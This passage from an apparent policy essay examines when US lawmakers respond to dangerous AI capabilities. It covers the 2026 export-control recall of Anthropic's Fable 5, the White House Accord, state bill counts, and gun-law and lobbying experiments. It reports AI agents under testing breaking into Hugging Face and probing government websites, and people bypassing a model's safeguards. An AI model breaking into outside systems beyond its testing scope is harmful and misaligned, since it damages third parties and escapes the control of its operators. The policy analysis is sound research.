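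Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) reported that concern over Mythos had triggered the order. The timing and content support this. A draft was ready for signature about six weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and it defined the models it covered by their hacking abilities, which had made Mythos Preview famous. Anthropic had not yet released any model of that class to the general public. The order is therefore the clearest case in 2026 of executive action taken before the public could use a capability, though it placed no binding duty on developers.

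Anthropic widened access on the day Trump signed. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that about 150 more organisations would join and that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The model had by then been in restricted use for eight weeks. A House subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on frontier models and cybersecurity for 4 June, but Congress had passed no law.

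### Fable 5 and the export-control directive

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to attack computer systems. Anthropic also launched Mythos 5 that day. On 12 June the US government used export controls to force both models offline.

The directive prohibited Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in the time available, so it cut off everyone. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that this appeared to be the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, saw the directive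 as an escalation in the government's use of export controls on AI.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter did not explain the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed the results and found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said it had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the US government, AISI and others, and nobody had found a method that defeated them generally. It had warned at the launch that narrower methods probably existed. Anthropic argued that if regulators recalled every model with such a weakness, no developer could release anything.

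Anthropic accepted government control in principle. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process that Congress had set out in a statute and that was based on technical facts.

The administration's account reached the public mainly through unnamed officials. Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #2* quotes Axios and Politico reports of what happened. Amazon called officials on the evening of 11 June to share a report on how it had bypassed the safeguards and accessed capabilities that posed a national security threat. At least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Officials then tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and were told he was unavailable. He later joined three calls with about half a dozen officials, including Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and defended the safeguards. The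 government said it imposed the controls because Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness".

The administration and Anthropic disagree about basic facts. Administration officials said they had heard that Amodei was at a wellness retreat, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said he was on the phone within 75 minutes of the first request. According to Demir (2026), a source cited by Axios said officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models and did not describe the threat. The same source said the government had already tested Fable and approved its release. Another source, quoted by Zvi, said only that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected. The government's reversal would be much harder to defend if it had approved the release than if it had only failed to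 object.

Zvi thought the government had panicked over a harmless finding and punished Anthropic for its tone. But he accepted that officials might have been right, since outsiders could not yet check the technical claims, and he warned against assuming that the company would be right next time. He also thought the episode might do some good, because nobody could still claim that the government would never take such a drastic step. It had gone further than safety advocates had dared to propose, despite major economic and political consequences.

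Anthropic was judging the safety of its own product and had a large commercial interest in the answer, which is a good reason for someone else to have the final say. But the government should still have given its reasons, because without them neither Anthropic nor a court could tell whether the threat was real. An export control was also an odd remedy for the problem officials described. If people could get round the safeguards, an American criminal could do so as easily as a foreign one, yet the directive's wording applied only to foreigners. It stopped American criminals from using the models only because Anthropic had to shut them down completely.

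Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government relaxed the controls by allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Fable 5, the version meant for the general public, stayed offline. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department then removed the remaining controls, which it had never publicly explained, and that Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

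Supporters of the availability argument can make a strong case from these dates. The government produced a voluntary scheme during eight weeks of gated access, then issued a binding order under export rules within three days of general release. The State Department had also relied on export rules when it acted three days after Defense Distributed published its gun files.

Anthropic was already keeping Mythos Preview from the public in April and May, so the government had nothing to recall. The immediate cause of the June directive was a warning from other companies, and a vetted tester could have given the same warning without a public release. Amazon was already a Glasswing partner. General release let many more people test the safeguards, and they found a weakness within two days, but attackers also had access during that time.

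The directive also created no lasting rule. Officials issued it under an existing power and withdrew it after 18 days, and it gave the next developer no standard to meet. Even so, it worked much better than the letter about the gun files, because Anthropic could switch its models off.

### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

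*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes later disclosures of a fourth incident at Anthropic and others at Google and OpenAI. OpenAI's agents had broken into or probed outside systems, including American and Australian government websites. The companies were running these agents themselves, so the danger to outsiders did not depend on whether the public could use the models, and a law that applied only to public releases would not have covered these incidents.

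Two federal inquiries became public in September. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened one into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. If so, the disclosure can't have prompted the investigation, though it may have increased the pressure on the FTC.

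Some companies acted before Congress or the White House did. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging developers to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the promise. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

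Even this voluntary restraint carried a legal risk. Lau and colleagues report that four paying subscribers to AI chatbots filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking competition law by coordinating a slowdown. Whatever the merits of that case, a developer has a much better defence if a statute requires it to slow down than if it agrees with its rivals to do so.

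On 29 September, President Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier that month, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. Each company promised to set up internal controls and a dedicated oversight team, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent committee review the auditor's findings. Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", but no law requires the companies to keep it.

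Soon afterwards, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took charge of AI policy. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reports that it had 120 days to analyse the risks and opportunities of AI. The companies agreed to the Accord's first deadlines about nine weeks after the signing. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on 3 December to hire auditors by the end of the year and to adopt minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. They also agreed to "aim to" have a committee of each board review compliance by the end of January.

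The incidents probably helped move Trump from dismissing the danger to signing a document about it, but he chose a kind of document that no regulator or court can enforce. Actual break-ins, the last level on the scale of availability, led to a weaker federal measure than the disputed flaw in Fable 5 had in June.

### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's call for law

In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "critical" level for hacking ability, the highest in the company's safety rules. It confirmed this on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI limited the full abilities to a small group of testers, so people outside the company got restricted access to them at about the same time as the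 rest of the model became generally available.

On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for a mandatory national law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company's chief global affairs officer cited Astra's capabilities and evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. He proposed common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and compulsory incident reporting. The rules would apply only to the few companies building the most capable systems. He wanted Congress to act before it adjourned.

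Lehane seems to have had Kingdon's idea of a policy window in mind, since he wrote that the window was open "for now". But he also described a technical deadline for lawmakers to set up safeguards, because models from around the world, including open ones, will approach the abilities that only a few laboratories' systems have today. A government can inspect a handful of companies much more easily than everyone who has downloaded a model.

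This argument is nearly the reverse of the availability argument. If the best time to regulate a capability is while few people have it, a legislature that waits for general release acts too late. OpenAI only partly followed this reasoning, since it released Astra six days before asking for a law. As a compromise, it restricted access to Astra's strongest abilities, which let it sell the model without giving everyone its most dangerous functions.

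Lehane also wrote that the recent jump in capabilities OpenAI had seen had led it to support some California bills it had not endorsed before. The company saw that jump internally, so it did not need a public release to change its position. Legislators do not have this access unless a developer gives it to them or a law requires it.

OpenAI may not have been as cautious as Lehane's essay suggests. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. A company can sincerely want rules that also bind its competitors while being unwilling to slow down alone. Lehane's proposals can be judged on their merits, but his essay is poor evidence that releasing Astra was meant to help lawmakers.

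### Congress by December 2026

By 4 December 2026 Congress had not passed a binding statute on dangerous AI capabilities, though several states had gone further. In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. In late November the lawyer Tam wrote in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that several bipartisan proposals would require audits, incident reports or tests before release, but that none had become law.

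The US elections of 3 November changed the prospects for a government response. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities that take effect in January 2027, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. More than two dozen House members from both parties also formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, each of which would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

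- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. It would also let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

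Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. They say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The June order expressly avoided creating a licence, so if they are right, the voluntary system became nearly compulsory within six months.

Any bill still faces large obstacles. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* adds that the administration has opposed binding safety mandates, that Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and that Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and liability. Republicans controlled both chambers in September 2026, and power will be divided in 2027, so the failure to legislate may reflect party politics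 more than how available any model was.

Congress passed a law that deals with AI data centres, but it does not restrict what an AI model can do. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports that the bipartisan act, signed in December, speeds up approval of energy and infrastructure projects. It also requires new data centres to have a plan to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or to build their own power supply.

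This law offers some support for the popular version of the availability argument, in which politicians act on what voters encounter in daily life. People can see a data centre near their town and worry about their electricity bills, but few have watched an AI model break into a network. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so it is unclear how many of those voters were thinking about dangerous capabilities. The act also appealed strongly to businesses because it made building easier.

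### Other explanations for the timing

The table sets out how long the main federal responses took, with the British letter for comparison.

| Event | Response | Grade | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview announced and gated, 7 April | Treasury and Federal Reserve meet bank chiefs | Statement | Same day |
| Mythos Preview announced and gated, 7 April | British ministers' open letter | Statement | 8 days |
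| Mythos Preview announced and gated, 7 April | Executive order on voluntary testing | Executive action, voluntary for developers | 8 weeks |
| Fable 5 on general release, 9 June | Export-control directive | Executive action, binding for 18 days | 3 days |
| Hugging Face breach, mid-July | White House Accord | Voluntary agreement | 11 weeks |
| Any of these events | Federal statute on dangerous capabilities | Statute | None by 4 December |

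The June export-control directive is the government response that best fits the availability argument, but it also has the most obvious rival explanation, which is the government's existing dispute with Anthropic. Before April, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic was contesting the label in court. A federal appeals court declined to suspend the label in the week of the Mythos announcement. Bloomberg's sources thought Powell's presence at the bank meeting showed that officials were worried about the financial system and were not continuing the dispute. The directive is harder to separate from the dispute, because the government's complaint that Anthropic wasn't serious enough was about the company's attitude as much as its model. Zafar also mentions the Pentagon's label alongside the directive when describing the worsening relationship.

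In September, OpenAI released a version of Astra to the public with safeguards, much as Anthropic had done with Fable 5. OpenAI had rated the model at its highest level of danger for hacking, but no comparable order is known to have followed. Either the government had learned from June, or it was satisfied with Astra's safeguards, or it had treated Anthropic differently because of the earlier dispute. All three explanations count against the idea that general release is enough to make a government act.

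Rivalry with China pushed policy towards both looser and stricter regulation. Trump gave it as his reason for cancelling the first version of the executive order, which would have allowed officials more time with each model. It also makes export controls easier to justify, and a dispute over chip sales to China led members of both parties to seek stricter chip rules in the annual defence bill. If Congress passes those rules, they will limit other countries' access to AI hardware, but they are not a response to the release of a model.

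Some of the legislation was also under way before the events that might seem to explain it. Crowell & Moring notes that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill on frontier models in June, before the Hugging Face breach. Trahan's bill revises one that Obernolte had led with her. The breaches and the election may well still have made the later versions stricter, as ChatGPT did with the EU's AI Act.

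The effects of these events are also hard to separate because the events overlapped. By September, officials had seen Mythos Preview, the recall of Fable 5 and several break-ins, all within six months, and any of these could have contributed to the Accord. The government had also spent the summer setting up tests for models like Astra by the time Astra arrived. If OpenAI had released Astra in April, before any of this had happened, officials might have reacted very differently.

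## Bill counts, field experiments and surveys

Counting every AI bill avoids the bias towards memorable cases in histories of individual releases. When chance decides which states suffer an event or which legislators receive a message, any later difference in what they do has fewer possible causes, so researchers can learn more from it.

### AI laws in the states and hearings in Congress

State legislatures pass most American AI laws, and several organisations count them. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) publishes a yearly count. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found one state law on AI in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives fewer than 10 for 2020 and 150 for 2025. The 2026 edition counts a law only if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it leaves out deepfake bans that don't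 use the phrase.

Other trackers use different definitions. MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, covers both introduced bills and enacted laws in its *2025 State of State AI Policy* and gives an approximate figure for 2023 in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites official counts of bills aimed at the private sector. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* uses a much narrower definition. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports the totals kept by his centre at New York University.

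| Tracker and measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, laws | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| MultiState, laws | – | 99 | 144 |
| Brennen, laws | – | – | 159 |
| Future of Privacy Forum, bills that passed | – | – | 20 |
| MultiState, bills introduced | Under 200 | 634 | 1,208 |
| IAPP, private-sector bills introduced | 86 | – | 589 |

Totals for 2025 differ about eightfold depending on what each tracker counts as an AI law, but every tracker with more than one year of data shows a steep rise. Bill introductions rose faster than laws, so counting them exaggerates how much law the interest in AI is producing. By MultiState's figures, in 2024 states enacted about 16 percent as many AI bills as they introduced, and in 2025 they enacted about 12 percent as many.

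Many of the bills would not restrict anything. In *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, Langehennig and Roney (2026) searched about 1.45 million state bills, identified 3,124 on AI, and sorted those by purpose using a language model, with people checking its work. About 62 percent were regulatory, but one in four only set up a task force, study or report. Some AI laws limit regulation. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, for example, restricts the state's power to interfere with people's lawful use of computers, including AI tools.

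The clearest change in Congress was in hearings. Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at AI hearings in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch, and 102 in 2025. The sevenfold rise from 2022 to 2023 is the sharpest in any of these counts, but a hearing is the weakest kind of policy response. Industry's share of the witnesses also rose, from 13 percent in the 2017–2018 Congress to 37 percent in the Congress that began in 2025, which gave companies more chances to argue for or against regulation.

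### Why the rise does not prove that ChatGPT caused it

Legislators were writing AI bills before ChatGPT launched. *How New Issues Become Polarized* counts more than 150 in the states between 2019 and 2022. These bills are consistent with the availability argument, because employers and police forces were already using AI to sort job applications and recognise faces. But the number of bills was rising before the launch, so some of the later growth would have happened anyway.

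An interrupted time-series study is the usual way to estimate how much. The researcher fits a trend to the years before an event, extends it, and compares it with what happened. A simple version is

y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D

where y is the number of laws, t is the year and T is the year of the event. D is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The coefficient b is the old trend, c is any sudden jump, and d is any change in the rate of growth. No study of this kind on ChatGPT and legislation seems to have appeared.

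The result would depend heavily on the assumed trend. Suppose states passed one AI law in 2016 and nine in 2020. If the annual total had kept growing by two a year, it would have reached 19 in 2025. If it had kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would have reached 140, close to the actual 150. ChatGPT might explain most of the laws passed in 2025 under the first assumption, but hardly any under the second. The percentage estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the early counts, falling to 56 if states passed six laws in 2020. The early years have too few laws to show which trend is right.

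The legislative calendar also affects bill counts. Most states work in two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, and Texas and three other states meet only every second year. A rise in bills from an even year to an odd one may reflect little more than the number of legislatures in session.

The states also do not act independently. The civil liberties organisation ACLU (2026) used software to compare 1,804 state and federal bills from 2023 to April 2025, partly to trace how far model legislation had spread. If one group drafts a bill and legislators in ten states introduce it, the count rises by ten, although all ten bills come from the same proposal.

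Wider political and economic conditions also matter. The *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (NYU's CSMaP, 2025) found that cryptocurrency was the only one of eight technology topics on which states passed fewer laws than the year before. Since the other seven topics did not decline, part of the growth in AI law may reflect a general interest in regulating technology. *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) found less AI lawmaking in states where unemployment and inflation were rising. One of the researchers called the study "already dated" in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* because its data, which cover 181 bills, end in 2022.

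### Attention in parliaments and the press

ChatGPT's effect on public discussion is clearer than its effect on law. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the launch as a focusing event for public debate. It argues that earlier debates about AI were abstract and remote from daily life, and that OpenAI drew people in by releasing ChatGPT on a public website, where a technical paper or developer-only access would not have. This supports the idea that ease of use matters. But the study also describes the launch as a carefully staged media event, so the effect of access is hard to separate from the effect of publicity.

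More public attention could plausibly lead politicians to pay more attention. *Is technology governance changing* followed American discussion of AI from 2017 to 2019 and found that public attention tended to rise before federal policymakers' attention did. That order is consistent with voters influencing officials, but also with a separate cause, such as a scandal, reaching the public first and officials later.

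Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, studied opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. In their preliminary results, academics were steering the debate about AI while politicians said relatively little. But politicians can work on a bill without writing newspaper articles about it, and Sweden was taking part in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act at the time.

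*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) reports that speeches about AI in 33 parliaments rose from 1.06 percent of substantive debate in 2023 to a still small 1.70 percent in 2026. The share of those speeches that dealt with work rose from 18 to about 34 percent, which suggests that legislators increasingly connect AI with jobs, a subject their constituents know about. Because the series begins after ChatGPT's launch, it can't show whether attention jumped at that point. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares parliaments before and after the launch, but it studies how politicians framed AI, not how many laws they passed.

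### State laws in 2026

By 1 July 2026, states had enacted 109 AI laws, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had passed at least one fell from 39 to 29. If dangerous new capabilities quickly produced legislation, 2026 should have brought an increase. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a group that represents start-ups, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states, which suggests that legislators had not lost interest.

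Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, too late for many of these legislatures to draft and pass a new bill, since most finish their sessions by July. The federal government was also discouraging state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court and asked officials to consider withholding broadband money from states with burdensome ones. Brennen thinks this pressure may have reduced the number of states that acted, although he found no simple pattern by party or the amount of money at stake.

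The subjects of the new laws are more informative than their number. States passed 28 laws on data centres and 14 on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Only California and New York had passed companion chatbot laws in 2025. Illinois was the only state close to enacting a new safety law for the most advanced models. Many parents know about chatbots that talk to their children, so the chatbot laws fit the popular version of the availability argument, as does the federal law on data centres. But Trump's order had also said that the federal government should leave child safety and data centres to the states, which gave legislators a legal reason to prefer those subjects.

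### Mass shootings and gun laws

American gun laws offer a better statistical test of whether events change legislation. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) compares the dates and places of mass shootings with 20,409 gun bills that state legislators introduced between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. It defines mass shootings as attacks that killed at least four people and were unrelated to gangs or other crime, and it leaves out most killings within families.

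The study uses a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose legislators in a state introduce 16 gun bills in a normal year and 20 in the year after a mass shooting. If the number also rose by two in similar states without a shooting, the estimated effect is two bills, not four. Luca and colleagues did this for all states at once with the model

expected bills = exp(α + λ + δt + βS + γX)

where α stands for each state's usual level of activity and λ for anything that affected the whole country in a given year. The term δt lets each state have its own trend. S is 1 if the state had a mass shooting the year before, and X covers conditions such as unemployment and which party was in power. The effect of a shooting, after allowing for everything else, is exp(β) − 1.

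Luca and colleagues estimated that effect at 15 percent, or about 2.4 extra bills in an average state. The method works only if shootings happen at times unrelated to other causes of gun legislation. Of 32 economic, demographic and policy variables, only unemployment predicted shootings, and past gun bills did not. They also assigned imaginary shootings at random to states and years without a real one, and found no effect. Removing any single state from the data made little difference.

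In states with Republican legislatures, a shooting led to a 115 percent increase in the number of laws loosening gun restrictions. Shootings had no significant effect on the number of laws tightening restrictions under either party. That estimate is imprecise, partly because the people who classified the laws disagreed about nearly half of them. Shootings that killed ten or more people did appear to increase the number of stricter laws, but that result depends on only 11 combinations of state and year.

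A shooting draws attention to guns, but legislators respond according to what they already believe. Some Republican legislators argued that arming teachers would stop future attackers. Similarly, after an AI system breaks into a company's network, one legislature might restrict such systems while another removes limits on them so that defenders can use them.

News coverage probably explains part of the effect. An extra hour of gun-related television news after a shooting was associated with 13 percent more bills. Luca and colleagues also estimated, very roughly, that one death in a mass shooting prompted as many bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun killings. Legislators were responding to much more than the amount of harm, which is a reason to expect one dramatic AI incident to prompt more legislation than many small ones.

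The comparison with AI has two serious limits. First, a mass shooting is an incident, and people could buy guns in every year of the study, so the study does not test the effect of announcements or new technologies. Second, the method needs some states that the event did not affect. ChatGPT became available in every state on the same day, so λ, the term for national conditions, would absorb its effect. For the same reason, the study can't measure how a famous shooting influenced Congress.

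*Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf, 2021) compared places where mass shootings succeeded with places where they failed, since these are more alike. A successful shooting reduced the Republican vote share in its county by 1.7 percentage points, so nearby voters moved away from the party whose legislatures were loosening gun laws. Researchers could compare AI-assisted attacks that succeeded with similar ones that security staff stopped, but they would need companies to report the failed attacks.

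### Messages and briefings to legislators

Field experiments can test persuasion directly, because the researcher decides who hears what. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email one of six messages, chosen at random, to each of more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Each message contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and emphasised either competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

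Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link, registered for an online seminar or attended one. Compared with the plain background message, expert information increased this engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. The difference between the two was too small to show that stories work better. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about economic competition. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) also reports that legislators in states without an AI law were more likely to respond, as were those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

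These are relative increases, which can seem larger than they are. If 3 percent of offices would have responded to the background message, a 34 percent increase would bring the figure to about 4 percent. Clicking a link also takes almost no effort, and a legislator who does so may never propose a bill, or may use the information to oppose one.

Even so, the experiment is evidence against the idea that legislators pay no attention until they have used a technology. An email interested some of them in AI without offering them a new system to try. The experiment is weaker evidence about announcements, because the messages mostly concerned technology that already existed. Police, for example, were already using facial recognition when they arrested Williams. A warning about a system that only its developer has seen might seem less believable, or more alarming.

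The political scientist Adam Zelizer measured legislators' positions on real bills, which is closer to measuring votes. In *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he describes briefing about 75 members of a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave each member four chosen at random, so he could compare the positions of members who had been briefed on a bill with those of members who had not. The think tank presents the work as an optimistic account of lawmakers. But Zelizer was working for a caucus inside the legislature, and members may trust a colleague's adviser more than an AI company's.

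Experiments on lobbying have been less encouraging. Phone calls from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill. Lobbyists changed the positions of legislative staff over dinner, but not in meetings at the capitol. If the setting matters this much, a private evening with a chief executive might influence an official more than anything the technology does.

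### Surveys and demonstrations

Surveys can show whether opinion moved after a release if pollsters asked the same question beforehand. The Pew Research Center, an American pollster, has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. In 2021, 37 percent were more concerned than excited, and in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, 38 percent were. By August 2023 the figure was 52 percent. The launch itself seems to have changed opinion much less than the months of use and news coverage that followed. Prominent researchers also published warnings about AI during those months, so the survey can't show how much of the change came from experience of the technology and how much from what people heard about it.

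We can't infer what legislators will do from public concern, and legislators are harder to survey than the public. *How New Issues Become Polarized* uses answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states, fewer than 2 percent of the country's total. It examines how AI policy becomes a partisan issue, which matters here because the gun study found that parties can respond to the same event in opposite ways. But legislators who agree to answer questions about AI may be unusually interested in it, and a single survey can't show whether a release changed their minds. Surveying the same legislators again after an event like the break-ins of July 2026 would be much more informative.

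Some people try to change legislators' minds by showing them AI at work. In May 2023 Sam Altman met members of Congress privately and over dinner. Gulf News' *Why is US Congress racing to regulate AI* reports that he amused them by having ChatGPT write a speech for the chamber floor. ChatGPT was already public, so he wasn't revealing a capability OpenAI had withheld. Such a demonstration may make officials more familiar with AI without making them more worried about it.

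Two American nonprofits, Palisade Research and CivAI, give demonstrations meant to worry people. CivAI builds interactive examples of misuse, such as fake images and scam messages written for a particular victim. Palisade studies how AI systems can hack or deceive, and briefs policymakers on its findings. Officials who accept an invitation to a demonstration may already be concerned, which makes it hard to tell how much of their alarm afterward is due to what they saw. Randomly choosing which interested officials see a demonstration would avoid this problem.

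### An experiment on announcement and access

Neither Schiff and Schiff nor Zelizer compared hearing about a technology with using it. Researchers could safely make that comparison with a capability that a developer already plans to restrict. They would randomly assign willing legislators to read an announcement, watch a demonstration, use the system under supervision in a secure room, or get a briefing on an unrelated subject. All four sessions would be the same length, and the first three would present the same facts, so that those three would differ mainly in access.

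After a year, the researchers would count the bills each member had sponsored and the votes each had cast. People who did not know which group a member was in would judge whether each bill tightened or loosened the law, as the coders did in the gun study. Clicks and expressions of concern would be secondary measures.

The main obstacle is the number of legislators required. Suppose 5 percent of those who read the announcement would sponsor a bill, and hands-on use raised this to 8 percent. Each group would need about 1,050 members to give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. The four groups would then total 4,200, more than half of all state legislators. If hands-on use raised the figure to 15 percent, about 140 in each group would be enough. Members of the same legislature talk to one another, so the researchers might have to assign whole legislatures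 to a group, which would make small effects even harder to detect.

Such an experiment would test only what officials learn from their own use, not the popular version of the availability argument. A company could test that version by releasing a harmless product first in randomly chosen states, then comparing the bills introduced in each state before the product reached the rest. Residents of the states that had to wait would still read about the product in the news, and some would find a way to use it. Legislators might also react differently to a product that could hurt people, which no company could responsibly release for an experiment.

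## Whether law should wait for availability

Even a perfect experiment would show only when legislators act, not whether they are right to wait. People who want lawmakers to wait also disagree about what to wait for. Some want to see the technology in ordinary use, some want proof that it has hurt someone, and some want only better science. For a dangerous AI model, these conditions can be met years apart, and proof of harm may come only with a disaster.

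### Regulating use instead of training

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) made a detailed case for waiting, four years after Howard's essay on GPT-2. It responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for developing "frontier" AI, meaning the most powerful models. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. Howard wanted the law to regulate what people do with a model rather than its development.

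Howard argued that a model is only a mathematical function, which harms nobody until someone uses it. It is also a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A law that demanded such a guarantee would stop developers from publishing open weights and leave the public with a restricted service. Only a few companies, and anyone who stole from them, would have the full model. Howard thought this imbalance of power could do more damage than the misuse lawmakers feared.

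He then argued that early licensing is a mistake in either of two possible futures. If AI turns out to be an important but ordinary technology, existing liability law can deal with misuse, so licensing is unnecessary. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing gives control of it to a few companies and a licensing board.

The second half of this argument assumes that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. This assumption is more plausible for software than for engineered viruses, for the reasons Shevlane and Dafoe gave. Howard's answer was to protect the places an attacker would need to go, such as chemical laboratories. He accepted that securing every benchtop DNA printer would be "a big job", but thought it would be smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers.

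Howard's line between development and use has become harder to draw. In 2026, AI agents broke into other companies' systems while their developers were still testing them. Howard could reply that testing is a kind of use, but then a law on use would have to apply inside the laboratory, which is close to what he opposed.

Howard also believed that society had time to learn. He cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1 percent. Forecasts have changed a lot since then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power now give central estimates in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of AI researchers has a median of 2047. It warns that none of these methods has a track record of predicting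 AGI. But a model can be dangerous without being an AGI, as Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws showed.

His best point is that a bad law can be as hard to undo as a bad technology. Companies that profit from a rule will defend it, and large companies can afford lawyers and paperwork that a start-up cannot. But his example of leaded petrol, borrowed from other writers, supports the opposite conclusion. The bad solution there was a product, and manufacturers developed safer alternatives only when legislators intervened.

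Howard opposed early control over who may train and share models, but he supported other early legal measures, including rules for high-risk uses, a duty to disclose when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and labels that describe how a developer built a model.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature passed the kind of bill Howard opposed. SB 1047 would have applied to very expensive AI models and imposed duties on developers before a model existed. Before starting a model's initial training, a developer would have needed to be able to shut the model down completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

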